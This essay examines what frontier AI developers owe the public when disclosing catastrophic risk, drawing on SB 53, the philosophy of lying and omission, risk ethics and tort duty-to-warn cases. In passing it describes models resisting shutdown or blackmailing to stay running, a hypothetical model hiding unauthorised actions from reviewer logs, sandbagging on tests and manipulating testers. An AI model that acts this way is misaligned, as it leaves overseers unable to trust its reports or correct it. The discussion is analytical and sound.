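# What AI developers owe the public in honest disclosure of catastrophic risk

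## What AI developers know, whom they tell, and what honesty can mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and lawmakers use that amount to decide which companies their rules cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has the same two thresholds, according to the National Law Review.

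These companies describe three main kinds of catastrophe. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a model to help build a weapon or break into computer systems. The second is loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it. The third arises when companies hand AI research over to their models, so that each new generation arrives before staff can test and secure it. Anthropic described all three in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights warnings that bad actors could develop weapons with Anthropic's models, that models could resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate.

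California's legislature gave the phrase "catastrophic risk" a legal meaning. Under SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, storage or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

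- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It is narrower than ordinary usage, in which a catastrophic risk is the chance of any very large harm, such as mass death or loss of human control over AI. It also seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human is then supervising. Automated AI research is covered only indirectly, by a requirement that large developers describe how they manage the risks of using their own models internally.

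People outside a company can test a released model, and some find dangerous behaviour that way, but they cannot see the company's own test results or the incidents its staff dealt with quietly. They may not know that a stronger model exists, since a company can use one internally for months before releasing it. They also have little idea how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's prospectus, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, concedes that people may get round its screening and monitoring systems, that these may fall out of date, and that staff may switch them off by accident. Readers still do not know whether any of this has happened recently. Deciding that a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, by Anthropic's own account, and outsiders usually do not learn which staff would have decided differently.

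Developers know more about a danger than the people exposed to it can know, a gap called an epistemic asymmetry. The California legislature was addressing this gap when it found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. Developers share some of what they know outside the company in four kinds of document.

| Document | What it holds | Who reads it |
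|---|---|---|
| System card | What a new model can do, which tests staff ran on it and what they found | The public, at release |
| Safety framework | The company's standing rules: which capabilities count as dangerous, which safeguards they call for, who decides | The public |
| Risk report | The company's overall judgement of the danger from its models, including models that only its own staff use | Some companies publish theirs; California receives summaries on internal use in confidence |
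| Incident report | What went wrong, when, and why it was serious | Regulators, mostly in confidence |

Five audiences have a stake in what these documents contain, and each can do something different with the same fact. Members of the public can avoid a product or press for rules. Regulators can investigate. Rival developers can look for the same fault in their own models, though nobody writes any of the four documents for them. Investors can decide what the company is worth, and they have their own document, the prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second one for everybody else. Employees can object internally or, in some circumstances, report the matter outside the company. A company may therefore be open with one audience but not with another.

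### One finding, handled five ways

Suppose a safety team testing a new model finds that in 15 of 500 long tasks, the model did something it had no permission to do and left it out of the log that human reviewers read. California's lawmakers had something like this in mind when they wrote SB 53. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to subvert the developer's monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The same conduct can therefore be reportable in daily use but not in such a test.

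If a spokesperson has read the finding that the model hid its actions and tells a journalist that it never does, she lies. Under the most widely accepted definition in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lies by stating to someone else what she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The addressee may be a general audience, so a published report can contain a lie. The statement does not have to be false. If a logging error had produced the finding and the model had hidden nothing, the spokesperson would still have lied, because she believed her statement was false.

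In a large organisation, a spokesperson whom nobody told about a finding does not lie when she denies it, even though her denial is false. She may still be guilty of what the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls negligent falsehood. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a talk about misleading statistics, Saul (2021) describes a health official who vaguely remembers hearing that COVID-19 rates are falling and announces it at a press conference without checking. The claim is false, and he is guilty of negligent falsehood. A bartender who passes the same rumour to a friend perhaps is not, because he owes less care. A company's safety spokesperson owes a degree of care much closer to the official's.

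Saul also drops the intention to deceive from her definition of lying. According to a review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her definition requires that the speaker says something she believes false in a setting where she takes herself to be guaranteeing its truth. Her example is a frightened witness who denies having seen a murder although everyone in court knows that a camera recorded him watching it. So if the finding had leaked and every journalist in the room already knew of it, a flat denial would be a lie on Saul's definition but not on the traditional one.

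Now suppose that the journalist asks whether the model ever hides its actions, and the spokesperson truthfully replies that reviewers read every log the model produces. The reply doesn't answer the question, because the hidden actions were never in the logs. Saul calls this a deliberately misleading statement, meaning that the speaker says something true in order to lead the audience into a false belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. He has, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers also call such a statement a palter. It is not a lie on the traditional definition, but it is deception if the audience is misled.

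A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. If the company announced only that it ran 500 tests for concealment before release, most readers would assume that the model passed. The clearest wording comes from Sotomayor (2024), writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court in the securities case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners*. Half-truths, she writes, "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information" (quoted in SCOTUSblog). Her example is a child who has eaten a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert. Half-truths and palters overlap a good deal, but Saul's definition depends on what the speaker intends and the court's on what the words leave out. A press officer who drafted the announcement without thinking about how people would read it would have told a half-truth without meaning to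 deceive anybody, which Saul would call negligent misleading.

A company that never mentions concealment commits a pure omission, like the child who says nothing about the cake. The securities rule in *Macquarie* covers half-truths but not pure omissions. However, Sotomayor confined the term to silence "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning" to it, and circumstances often do. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites a prospective juror in California who stayed silent when the court questioned the panel; the court took his silence for a "no", and he was guilty of perjury. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds, more broadly, that withholding information can be deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. If the company has promised to publish every finding of concealment in its system cards, its silence is no longer a pure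 omission, because readers will take a card without one to mean that the testers found nothing.

If newspapers report on their own initiative that a company's model is fully transparent, and nobody at the company corrects them, it is harder to say whether the company has deceived the public. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 account the Stanford Encyclopedia entry reviews, count allowing someone to go on believing a falsehood as deception by omission. The traditional definition requires a deceiver to cause the false belief, so by that definition the company has deceived no one. Either account can distinguish a public that is mistaken because it trusts the newspaper story from one that is ignorant because it has never considered the question.

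A company can legitimately withhold part of what it knows if it publishes the finding and how often it occurred, keeps back the technique by which the model escaped the log because others could copy it to defeat monitoring, and tells readers that it has done so. The usual starting point is the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Secrets*, which argues that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Bok was stricter about institutions than about private people. According to King's 1983 review of the book, *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, she leaned towards disclosure in public matters, and where some secrecy is inevitable, as in military affairs, she wanted the reasons for it made public even if the secrets were not. SB 53 has much the same structure. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must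 describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and it must keep the full version for five years.

In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon thinks Bok is too lenient about secrecy, which he distinguishes from reticence. Someone who does not tell a stranger on a plane what she earns is merely reticent, since her salary has no bearing on the conversation. Keeping a secret means withholding something one believes is relevant, and Mahon argues that this is wrong unless something justifies it, though less wrong than lying. The speaker would want the information if the positions were reversed, so withholding it treats the listener as less deserving than herself. By this reasoning, an executive who would badly want to know that a competitor's model hid its actions can hardly claim that nobody needs to know the same about his own. Bok and Mahon come close to agreeing about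 a company that withholds evidence of catastrophic risk, since both views require it to be able to give its reasons.

### The duty not to deceive and the duty to volunteer

These cases involve two separate duties. The negative duty is not to deceive, whether by lies, misleading truths or deliberate half-truths. The positive duty is to volunteer information that nobody has asked for. A company can satisfy the negative duty by saying nothing about its model. Candid disclosure requires both duties, because it means telling people what they need to know about a risk, truthfully, in time and without being forced. (Mahon uses "candor" to mean saying more than a conversation calls for.) Some moral theories include only the negative duty. On Mahon's reading, W. D. Ross recognised a duty not to lie but no duty not to keep secrets. SB 53 imposes both duties. It prohibits frontier developers from making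 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it requires them to publish and report certain things whether or not anyone asks.

How much the negative duty demands depends partly on whether misleading people with true statements is less wrong than lying to them. Webber (2023) sets out three answers. Saul sees no moral difference, since the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or much in method. Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse because it exploits the hearer's trust in both what a speaker asserts and what she implies, while lying exploits only one kind of trust. Webber thinks lying is generally worse. The best-known defence of the misleader, which Jonathan Adler drew from Kant, is that the hearer makes the false inference himself and so bears part of the responsibility. Saul replies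 that a man who walks through a dangerous district with a bulging wallet also contributes to his own mugging, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was unpersuaded because the man with the wallet is passive, whereas a misled hearer has to form the belief.

That objection has some force between two people who can question each other, but much less when one of them holds all the evidence. A reader of a system card cannot rerun the 500 tests or check the inference that the company's wording suggests. Saul seems to have the stronger argument here, and "every word was true" is a weak defence for a developer.

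A strict negative duty on its own, however, discourages disclosure. A company can be accused of leaving something out of anything it publishes about concealment, while a competitor that publishes nothing runs no such risk. Lawyers who care only about that duty will advise saying less. A positive duty removes the advantage of silence. The two duties also overlap at the point Carson identified, because a company can deceive people by keeping quiet if its role leads them to expect warnings of danger. Much then depends on whether developing a dangerous technology, and knowing more about it than anyone else, is enough to put a company in that role when it has made no promise and no statute applies.

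## Whether knowing more about a danger creates a duty to tell

The argument that this is enough starts from the epistemic asymmetry between developers and everybody else. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- People who face a serious risk have a claim to the information they need to protect themselves, to object, or to consent.
- AI developers hold information of this kind that nobody else can get.
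- Developers create the risk and profit from it.
- So developers owe those people disclosure.

The argument fails without the claim to information, since a developer's test results would be private property like any other. It also applies only to information that is hard to get, because a company has no duty to tell people what they could easily find out. That includes unpublished test results and quietly handled incidents, but not the contents of a published system card. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this kind of secrecy in the 2024 Right to Warn open letter.

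Knowing about a danger seems to create some duty to tell, even for someone who did not cause it. Suppose a university researcher finds that a model somebody else built will teach a novice to make a nerve agent. Most people would say that she ought to tell somebody, even though she earns nothing from the model. This is the ordinary duty to help others when helping is easy, and it weakens if speaking up would ruin her. A developer has a weaker excuse for staying silent to protect itself, because it is the one putting people in danger. A driver whose brakes have failed has to sound the horn even if it embarrasses him. Creating the risk therefore turns a weak duty into a strict one. Profit matters less, since a charity that trained the same model would owe the same disclosure. But profit gives a company a motive for silence, so outsiders have less reason to assume that its silence means safety.

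A company helps create the risk if it builds a model knowing that a terrorist might use it to make a weapon. Developers might deny this because the terrorist does the killing, but the model would still have helped. Competition does not justify keeping quiet about the danger either. Companies argue that if they held back, a competitor would build the same thing, but that could at most justify building a dangerous model.

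### One deployment, two estimates

Suppose that deploying a model will save 300 lives through better medical diagnosis, but that if its safeguards fail, 10,000 people will die. From what the company has published, outsiders put the chance of failure at 1 percent. That means 100 expected deaths against 300 lives saved, so they approve. The company's internal risk assessment puts the chance at 8 percent, which means 800 expected deaths. Outsiders would have refused if they had seen that figure, so the company changed their decision by withholding it, even though it may never have said anything about the probability of failure.

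Outsiders could change their minds without fully accepting the company's figure. The deployment breaks even at 3 percent. An outsider who averages the two estimates, giving the company's a weight of *w*, arrives at 1 + 7*w* percent, which exceeds 3 percent when *w* is greater than two-sevenths. She will therefore refuse if she gives the company's estimate a 30 percent weight.

Silence can also do harm when the danger is smaller than outsiders fear. If outsiders feared a 5 percent chance of failure and the company had good evidence that it was 0.1 percent, silence would block a deployment that would save 300 lives and cause 10 expected deaths. But a company has a strong incentive to publish evidence like that, so the estimates it withholds will mostly be unfavorable. Outsiders could learn to treat silence as bad news, but only if they knew that the company had made an estimate.

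Expected deaths are a disputed guide to a decision like this. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts them for cases like seat-belt rules. If compulsory belts lower a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because luck evens out over many accidents. It cannot even out in a single deployment, where either nobody dies or 10,000 people do. Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by the average in a one-off case, so a person could reasonably refuse a 1 percent risk, and the company's silence would not affect her decision. But it would affect everyone whose limit lies between 1 and 8 percent, because they would accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one.

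### Risks that nobody agreed to

The example assumes that the people at risk should have a say. Hansson thinks they should because everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk of harm by other people. A *prima facie* right is one that other considerations can override. This one must sometimes give way, or nobody could drive a car through a town, and Hansson asks when it should.

Hansson answers by testing rules and rejecting them. If a risk were acceptable whenever total benefits outweighed total risks, a factory could slowly poison its neighbours for the sake of customers far away. If each person had to gain more than she risked from every activity, any pedestrian could stop the traffic. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system in which people exchange risks. You put up with my driving, and I put up with yours or with the factory that makes something you use. But such a system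 might give one class a protected life and leave another to do the dangerous work, only slightly better off than it would be outside society. In his final version, others may expose a person to a risk only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage too.

Hansson does not discuss disclosure in the paper, but a duty to disclose follows fairly directly from his rule. The 300 patients and the 10,000 people at risk may live in different countries. Under the rule, the company must give the people at risk reasons why they in particular should bear the risk, and they cannot judge those reasons without knowing how large it is. Even if everybody eventually gains from medical and economic progress, as a developer may reply, whether the exchange is fair depends a good deal on whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 8 percent.

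*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), begins with a taxi driver who comes to a rising bridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was then about to release its GPT-5 model. He thinks each of three differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, the benefits and possible losses are both vastly greater, and the driver asks first. The point about probability is debatable, since an unknown risk could turn out to be smaller than 1 percent as well as larger, but the point about asking is hard to dispute. Unlike the passengers, who can see the bridge, the public cannot see the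 danger for itself, so asking people would mean little unless Altman first told them what his company's tests had found.

Häggström judges that the risk of extinction from AI is already well into double-digit percentages. He grants that others may contest this, but he puts the burden on developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small. To meet that burden, a company has to disclose its evidence.

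He also warns against judging releases one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development over a risk of extinction below 2 percent. If every company applied that limit separately to each new model, the risks would accumulate. At 2 percent each, the chance of surviving 35 independent releases is slightly under one half. People outside the companies can't add up the total risk unless each company discloses its share.

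### Information that a company has paid for

Companies spend a great deal of money finding out what their models can do, and people may usually keep to themselves what they have paid to learn. The best-known defence of this idea is *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, by the legal scholar Anthony Kronman (1978). He asks when somebody who knows that the other party to a contract is mistaken may stay silent and profit from the mistake. His answer depends on how she got the information. If she found it by chance, a duty to disclose it would not discourage anyone from searching. If she searched for it deliberately, Kronman would treat her privilege of silence as a kind of property right, because otherwise people would search less than is good for society. Borden (2008), in *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*, explains that a buyer who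 had to reveal what he had found would hand the profit of his search to the seller.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ*, decided in 1817. A British naval blockade had cut trade through New Orleans. Early on 19 February 1815, a merchant named Organ heard that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, and soon after sunrise he called on the firm of Peter Laidlaw & Co. to buy 111 hogsheads of tobacco. One of the partners asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. The record does not show what, if anything, Organ replied. He bought the tobacco, and its value rose by 30 to 50 percent. Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no duty to pass on the news. He added that neither side may do anything to deceive the other, and he sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether Organ had.

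Marshall was speaking of information "equally accessible to both parties". A handbill announced the peace at eight that morning, at about the time the two men closed the deal. The public has no similar source for the results of a company's private tests.

Organ's news also concerned the market, and there was nothing wrong with the tobacco. Beside the judgment, the law report prints a passage from the French jurist Pothier, who retells Cicero's story of a merchant landing grain at Rhodes in a time of scarcity. The merchant knows that more ships are close behind. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes thought he could keep this to himself and sell at the current price, but his pupil Antipater disagreed. Even Diogenes was defending only a merchant who concealed a coming fall in price and whose grain was good to eat. According to Pothier, Thomas Aquinas allowed sellers to hide some defects in their goods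 but not those that could injure the buyer. Pothier considered even this too lenient.

Modern courts are strict about hidden defects in houses. In one of Borden's examples, *Obde v. Schlemeyer*, a Washington State court held that the seller of a house with termites had to tell the buyer. Kronman could explain the result, because a duty to disclose would hardly discourage homeowners from learning about their own homes. An AI developer that finds a dangerous flaw is more like the homeowner than Organ, since it learns a good deal about its models by building and using them. But Kronman's worry about incentives still partly applies, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes specialists and money, and a company that had to publish every bad result might test less.

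A larger obstacle to using Kronman here is that he is concerned with two people making a bargain. Laidlaw's partner could have pressed for an answer, held out for a better price or refused to sell. The people whom a model might kill have no deal with the company to refuse. Organ's silence moved money from one merchant to another, whereas a company that hides a hazard profits by leaving other people exposed to it, and society gets no use from the discovery until somebody acts on it. The law makes a similar distinction, as Craswell (2006) notes that products liability law often requires manufacturers to give warnings, separately from contract law's rules on what bargainers must tell each other. Kronman's defence does cover much of what developers know, such as how they made a model more capable, provided that keeping it secret puts nobody in danger.

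### When the developer does not know either

Developers often say that they do not fully understand their own models, which makes it unclear what they have to disclose. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that more research was needed. Häggström compares this with a report by Manhattan Project physicists on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists thought it very unlikely and also called for more work, and both organisations went ahead.

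He has little faith in the tests because no finite number of them can cover every situation a model will meet in use. A capable model might also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and make the results worthless. If he is right, the company's 8 percent figure hardly counts as knowledge.

The argument for a duty to tell requires only that developers have better evidence than the public does, not that they know the true risk. An outsider's estimate of 1 percent is also a guess, and a worse one, because the outsider has not seen the failed tests. Even if a company can honestly say only that it looked for a danger and could not rule it out, that is new information to people who assumed the danger had been ruled out.

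A duty to disclose only what a company already knew would reward companies for not looking, so they also need a duty to investigate. Hansson's discussion of standards of proof gives a reason for this second duty. Scientists rightly demand strong evidence before they accept a claim, but he doubts that someone deciding about a possible danger can defend ignoring early signs merely because the proof is incomplete. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no. The evidence is the same, but he now has much more to lose by being wrong. By the same reasoning, a check that is good enough for a research prototype may not be good enough for a model that millions of people will use.

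A duty to investigate also addresses most of Kronman's remaining worry. If a company must run the tests anyway, a duty to publish the results cannot discourage it from running them, though it might run them half-heartedly.

Nobody has settled how much investigation is enough. Häggström points out that testing can itself be dangerous, because the model may be good at manipulating its testers. He concludes that companies should not build ever more powerful models without meaningful guarantees of safety. That duty of restraint goes well beyond honesty. For disclosure, it is enough that developers test in proportion to what could go wrong and say plainly what they could not settle by testing.

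### Telling people who cannot refuse

Somebody who learns about an 8 percent risk may be unable to act on it. She can't check the figure, and she can't avoid the danger as she could avoid a medicine's risks by not taking it. But other people can act for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, an advance directive or a proxy can settle the matter when a patient lacks the capacity to decide. Legislators, regulators, journalists and academic researchers do something similar for members of the public, who have that capacity but lack the time and training.

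A company could agree and conclude that it need tell only the regulator, but voters have to judge whether the regulator acted well, and they can't do that if only the regulator and the company know the figure. Hansson also observes that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. It would help non-experts to know that the company's own staff disagreed, and by how much.

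A company that publishes its 8 percent and deploys the model anyway has been candid, but nobody has consented. A surgeon who explains the risks to a patient and then operates against her wishes has informed her without getting her consent. Consent requires the power to refuse, and it is difficult to see how everyone could have that power over a technology. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, counts scale among the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, because medicine typically involves one patient at a time. Hansson points out that if everyone had to agree, you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, which would produce "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts the dilemma that technological progress would stop if every person had a veto, but that people without one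 would bear risks they never agreed to.

Some philosophers fall back on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Hansson objects that people follow different rules for dealing with risk, and nobody has shown they would reach agreement. Developers have a simpler reason not to rely on it, since a company that believes people would agree if they knew the facts can tell them and find out. In the example, people would have said no.

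Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democracy. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Disclosure could help inform voters, but their refusal would have no effect without legislation. Even with legislation, most people at risk would have no vote. Americans cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Vietnam, whom the same failure could kill. This is one reason to want the binding international agreements that Häggström hopes will follow regulation in the United States.

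## The legal duty to warn, applied to AI developers

No international agreement on AI risk binds developers yet, but American courts have for decades required companies to warn people about dangerous products. A duty to warn requires telling people about a danger so that they can protect themselves or respond. It belongs to tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully injured her, and it varies from state to state because judges have built most of it case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, gathers the rules into books called Restatements, which bind a court only if the court adopts them, as many have.

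### The Restatement rules

Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) covers anyone who supplies a "chattel", or movable object, for someone else to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it has reason to know that the object is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, has no reason to think that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. This can apply to an ordinary seller. In a case on the Washington Courts site, a punctured metal tank released chlorine, and the trial judge dismissed some claims against the man who sold the tank but let the section 388 claim go forward.

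Bystanders can sue under section 388 if the supplier should have expected the object's use to endanger them, but the supplier has to warn only the users. This makes sense for a lawnmower, because the person pushing it normally wants to avoid hurting anyone nearby, but someone who uses an AI model to build a weapon doesn't share that aim. A developer could warn every customer as section 388 requires and leave the eventual victims no safer.

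The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, treats defects at the time of sale separately from liability that arises later, as FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains. Under section 2(c), a product is defective at the time of sale if the seller could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk with reasonable instructions or warnings, and leaving them out made the product unreasonably dangerous. A comment on section 2 adds that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. By that principle, an AI developer that could reasonably have built a better safeguard cannot rely on a warning in its terms of service instead.

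James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, later argued that an injured person should have to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. This would be easy for some AI risks. For example, a developer could tell a hospital not to give an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) access to patient records. A warning about a model that might help a stranger start an epidemic is much harder to write, because the reader would not know what to do with it.

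Section 10 deals with dangers that come to light after the sale. A seller is liable for failing to warn if a reasonable person in its position would have done so, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller is aware, or ought to be aware, of a substantial risk that the product will harm people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
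3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A judge must find evidence for all four factors before a jury may consider the claim. The drafters were cautious because a seller may have to trace buyers many years after the sale. Henderson and Twerski called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty", according to Law Journal Newsletters (2003).

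In *Jenks v. New Hampshire Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state's highest court would recognise the duty in section 10, and allowed evidence on it at trial. Roderick Jenks had been seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron, the manufacturer, had put its only warning about riding there on the dashboard. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who died in a similar fall had asked Textron to add a warning on the back, but the company lawyer who handled the letter apparently did not pass the request on. Textron objected that people at the track already knew the danger, and the court replied that section 10 concerns what a reasonable seller would assume, regardless of what the victim knew.

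Other courts have set different limits on the duty to warn. New Jersey's highest court held in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* that a manufacturer may have to take reasonable steps to notify buyers of what it learns after a sale, as Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), Minnesota's highest court found that the maker of a motor inside a ventilator had no duty after the sale to warn users of a possible fire hazard.

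### What a manufacturer should know

The first condition in section 10 depends on what a seller should know. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set a high standard for that knowledge in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 to 1969. The asbestos dust gave him asbestosis and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and he died before the trial. He had known the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed it dissolved in the lungs. None of the manufacturers had warned them, and none had tested its products' effects on the people who installed them.

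The court upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturers. It reasoned that manufacturers must know what an expert would know, so they must keep up with the science and test their products in proportion to the danger. They may not wait for someone else to warn of it.

The quality of the tests matters too. The opinion describes a 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A developer that finds no danger in a few weeks of testing and concludes that its model is safe may be making the same mistake, if the danger appears only after months of use or when many copies work together.

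A manufacturer also cannot stay silent because the probability of harm is tiny. The Fifth Circuit relied on *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, in which the manufacturer of a polio vaccine had not mentioned that about one person in a million would catch polio from it. The court in *Davis* required a warning because the harm was grave enough for people to want to decide for themselves. The Fifth Circuit thought that insulation workers had the same right to decide, and Borel had testified that he would have left the trade if he had known the danger. People who do not use AI have no similar way to avoid a catastrophe it causes.

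### When somebody else is the danger

A company might object that it has no duty to warn about other people's crimes. The Supreme Court of California considered a similar objection in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. According to her parents' complaint, the psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

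The court accepted that people generally have no duty to control a dangerous person or warn others about him, unless they have a special relationship with that person or the victim. It held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must therefore take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. This could mean warning the victim, warning people likely to tell the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The psychologist had called the police, but the parents could still sue over the failure to warn their daughter.

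Professional associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court decided that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because other warnings would save lives. It also hesitated to say that a therapist could keep quiet about a patient's plan to assassinate the President just because she could not be sure he would carry it out.

It is an open question whether a chatbot company has a special relationship with a user who types out a plan to kill someone. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows each of them far less well than a therapist knows a patient, although it may have a written record of the plan. The case against the developer is simpler if the model itself is the danger, because the court in *Tarasoff* required a special relationship only where the danger came from another person. It repeated the general principle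 that people owe care to everyone whom their own conduct foreseeably endangers. Nobody treats a model as another person in this sense, and its developer trained it, decides where it runs and can usually switch it off.

### A dangerous capability found after release

Suppose that six months after a model's release, the developer's staff discover that the model will explain how to make a nerve agent if asked in a certain way. Their pre-release tests had missed this.

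The developer now knows about the risk. Its lawyers could argue that the risk is not "substantial" because nobody is known to have used the method. But after *Davis*, a court is likely to consider how bad the harm would be as well as how probable it is. If the staff had never looked, *Borel* would make it difficult for the company to plead ignorance.

The second condition is easy to meet for business customers, since the developer has their accounts and email addresses and knows more about them than Textron knew about people on golf cars. Nobody can list the people a nerve agent might kill, but the developer could reach most of them through the press. It might then argue that they are already aware of the risk, because AI executives often talk about catastrophe. Borel also had some awareness of his risk. He knew the dust was harmful, but nobody had told him that it could kill him.

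Customers can act on a warning by restricting what their employees do with the model. But if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block the method or withdraw the model, and should do so before warning anyone. It cannot do this if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone run a copy, so a warning is then most of what it can still offer. Ordinary people can do little with a warning in either case, because the danger comes from a stranger they cannot avoid.

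Warning customers is a small burden, because emailing them costs almost nothing compared with tracing the owners of thirty-year-old machines. A public warning might help a poisoner choose a model, so the developer would have to leave out the method.

Section 10 therefore works fairly well for customers but badly for everyone else. It also applies only to sellers and distributors, so it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A developer that runs its model as a service, however, supplies it anew every day, and a court could reasonably treat each day's use as a new sale. The stricter rules for warnings at the time of sale would then apply, and the developer could not use the exceptions in section 10.

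### Customers, voters or the state

*Borel* discusses "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as new drugs for serious diseases, which a company may sell with a proper warning if they do enough good. A developer may argue that this allowance covers frontier models, since nobody can yet make one entirely safe. But the allowance depends on the patient being able to decline the drug. A bystander cannot decline the risk from a frontier model, so even an honest warning does not make the sale fair to her.

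If a warning should go to people who can act on it, the state is the best recipient of an urgent one. A government can order a company to withdraw a model, tell hospitals what symptoms to look for and have the police investigate a suspicious customer. Voters act much more slowly, through elections and pressure on legislators. They need to know how large the danger is, how often the safeguards have failed and whether officials were told in time, but they don't need instructions for causing the harm. *Tarasoff* suggests that a company should not assume it has done enough by informing one authority, since that authority may decide to do nothing.

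Tort law would have trouble enforcing a duty to warn the state or the voters. An injured person has to show that a proper warning would have prevented her injury. Borel could say that he would have changed jobs. A victim of a chemical attack would have to convince a jury that a warning would have led officials to stop the attack, or voters to elect people who would have stopped it. The duty also produces no compensation until somebody has been hurt, and after a catastrophe the company would probably be unable to pay. Legislatures can avoid these difficulties if they require reports by a fixed deadline.

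### Lawsuits against AI companies

The lawsuits so far mostly concern harm to individuals. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue most of her claims, including failure to warn, against the company behind the Character.AI chatbots. Her 14-year-old son had used them heavily before he killed himself. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for these claims, which matters because the 1998 Restatement covers only products. She did not decide whether the company had failed to give a proper warning.

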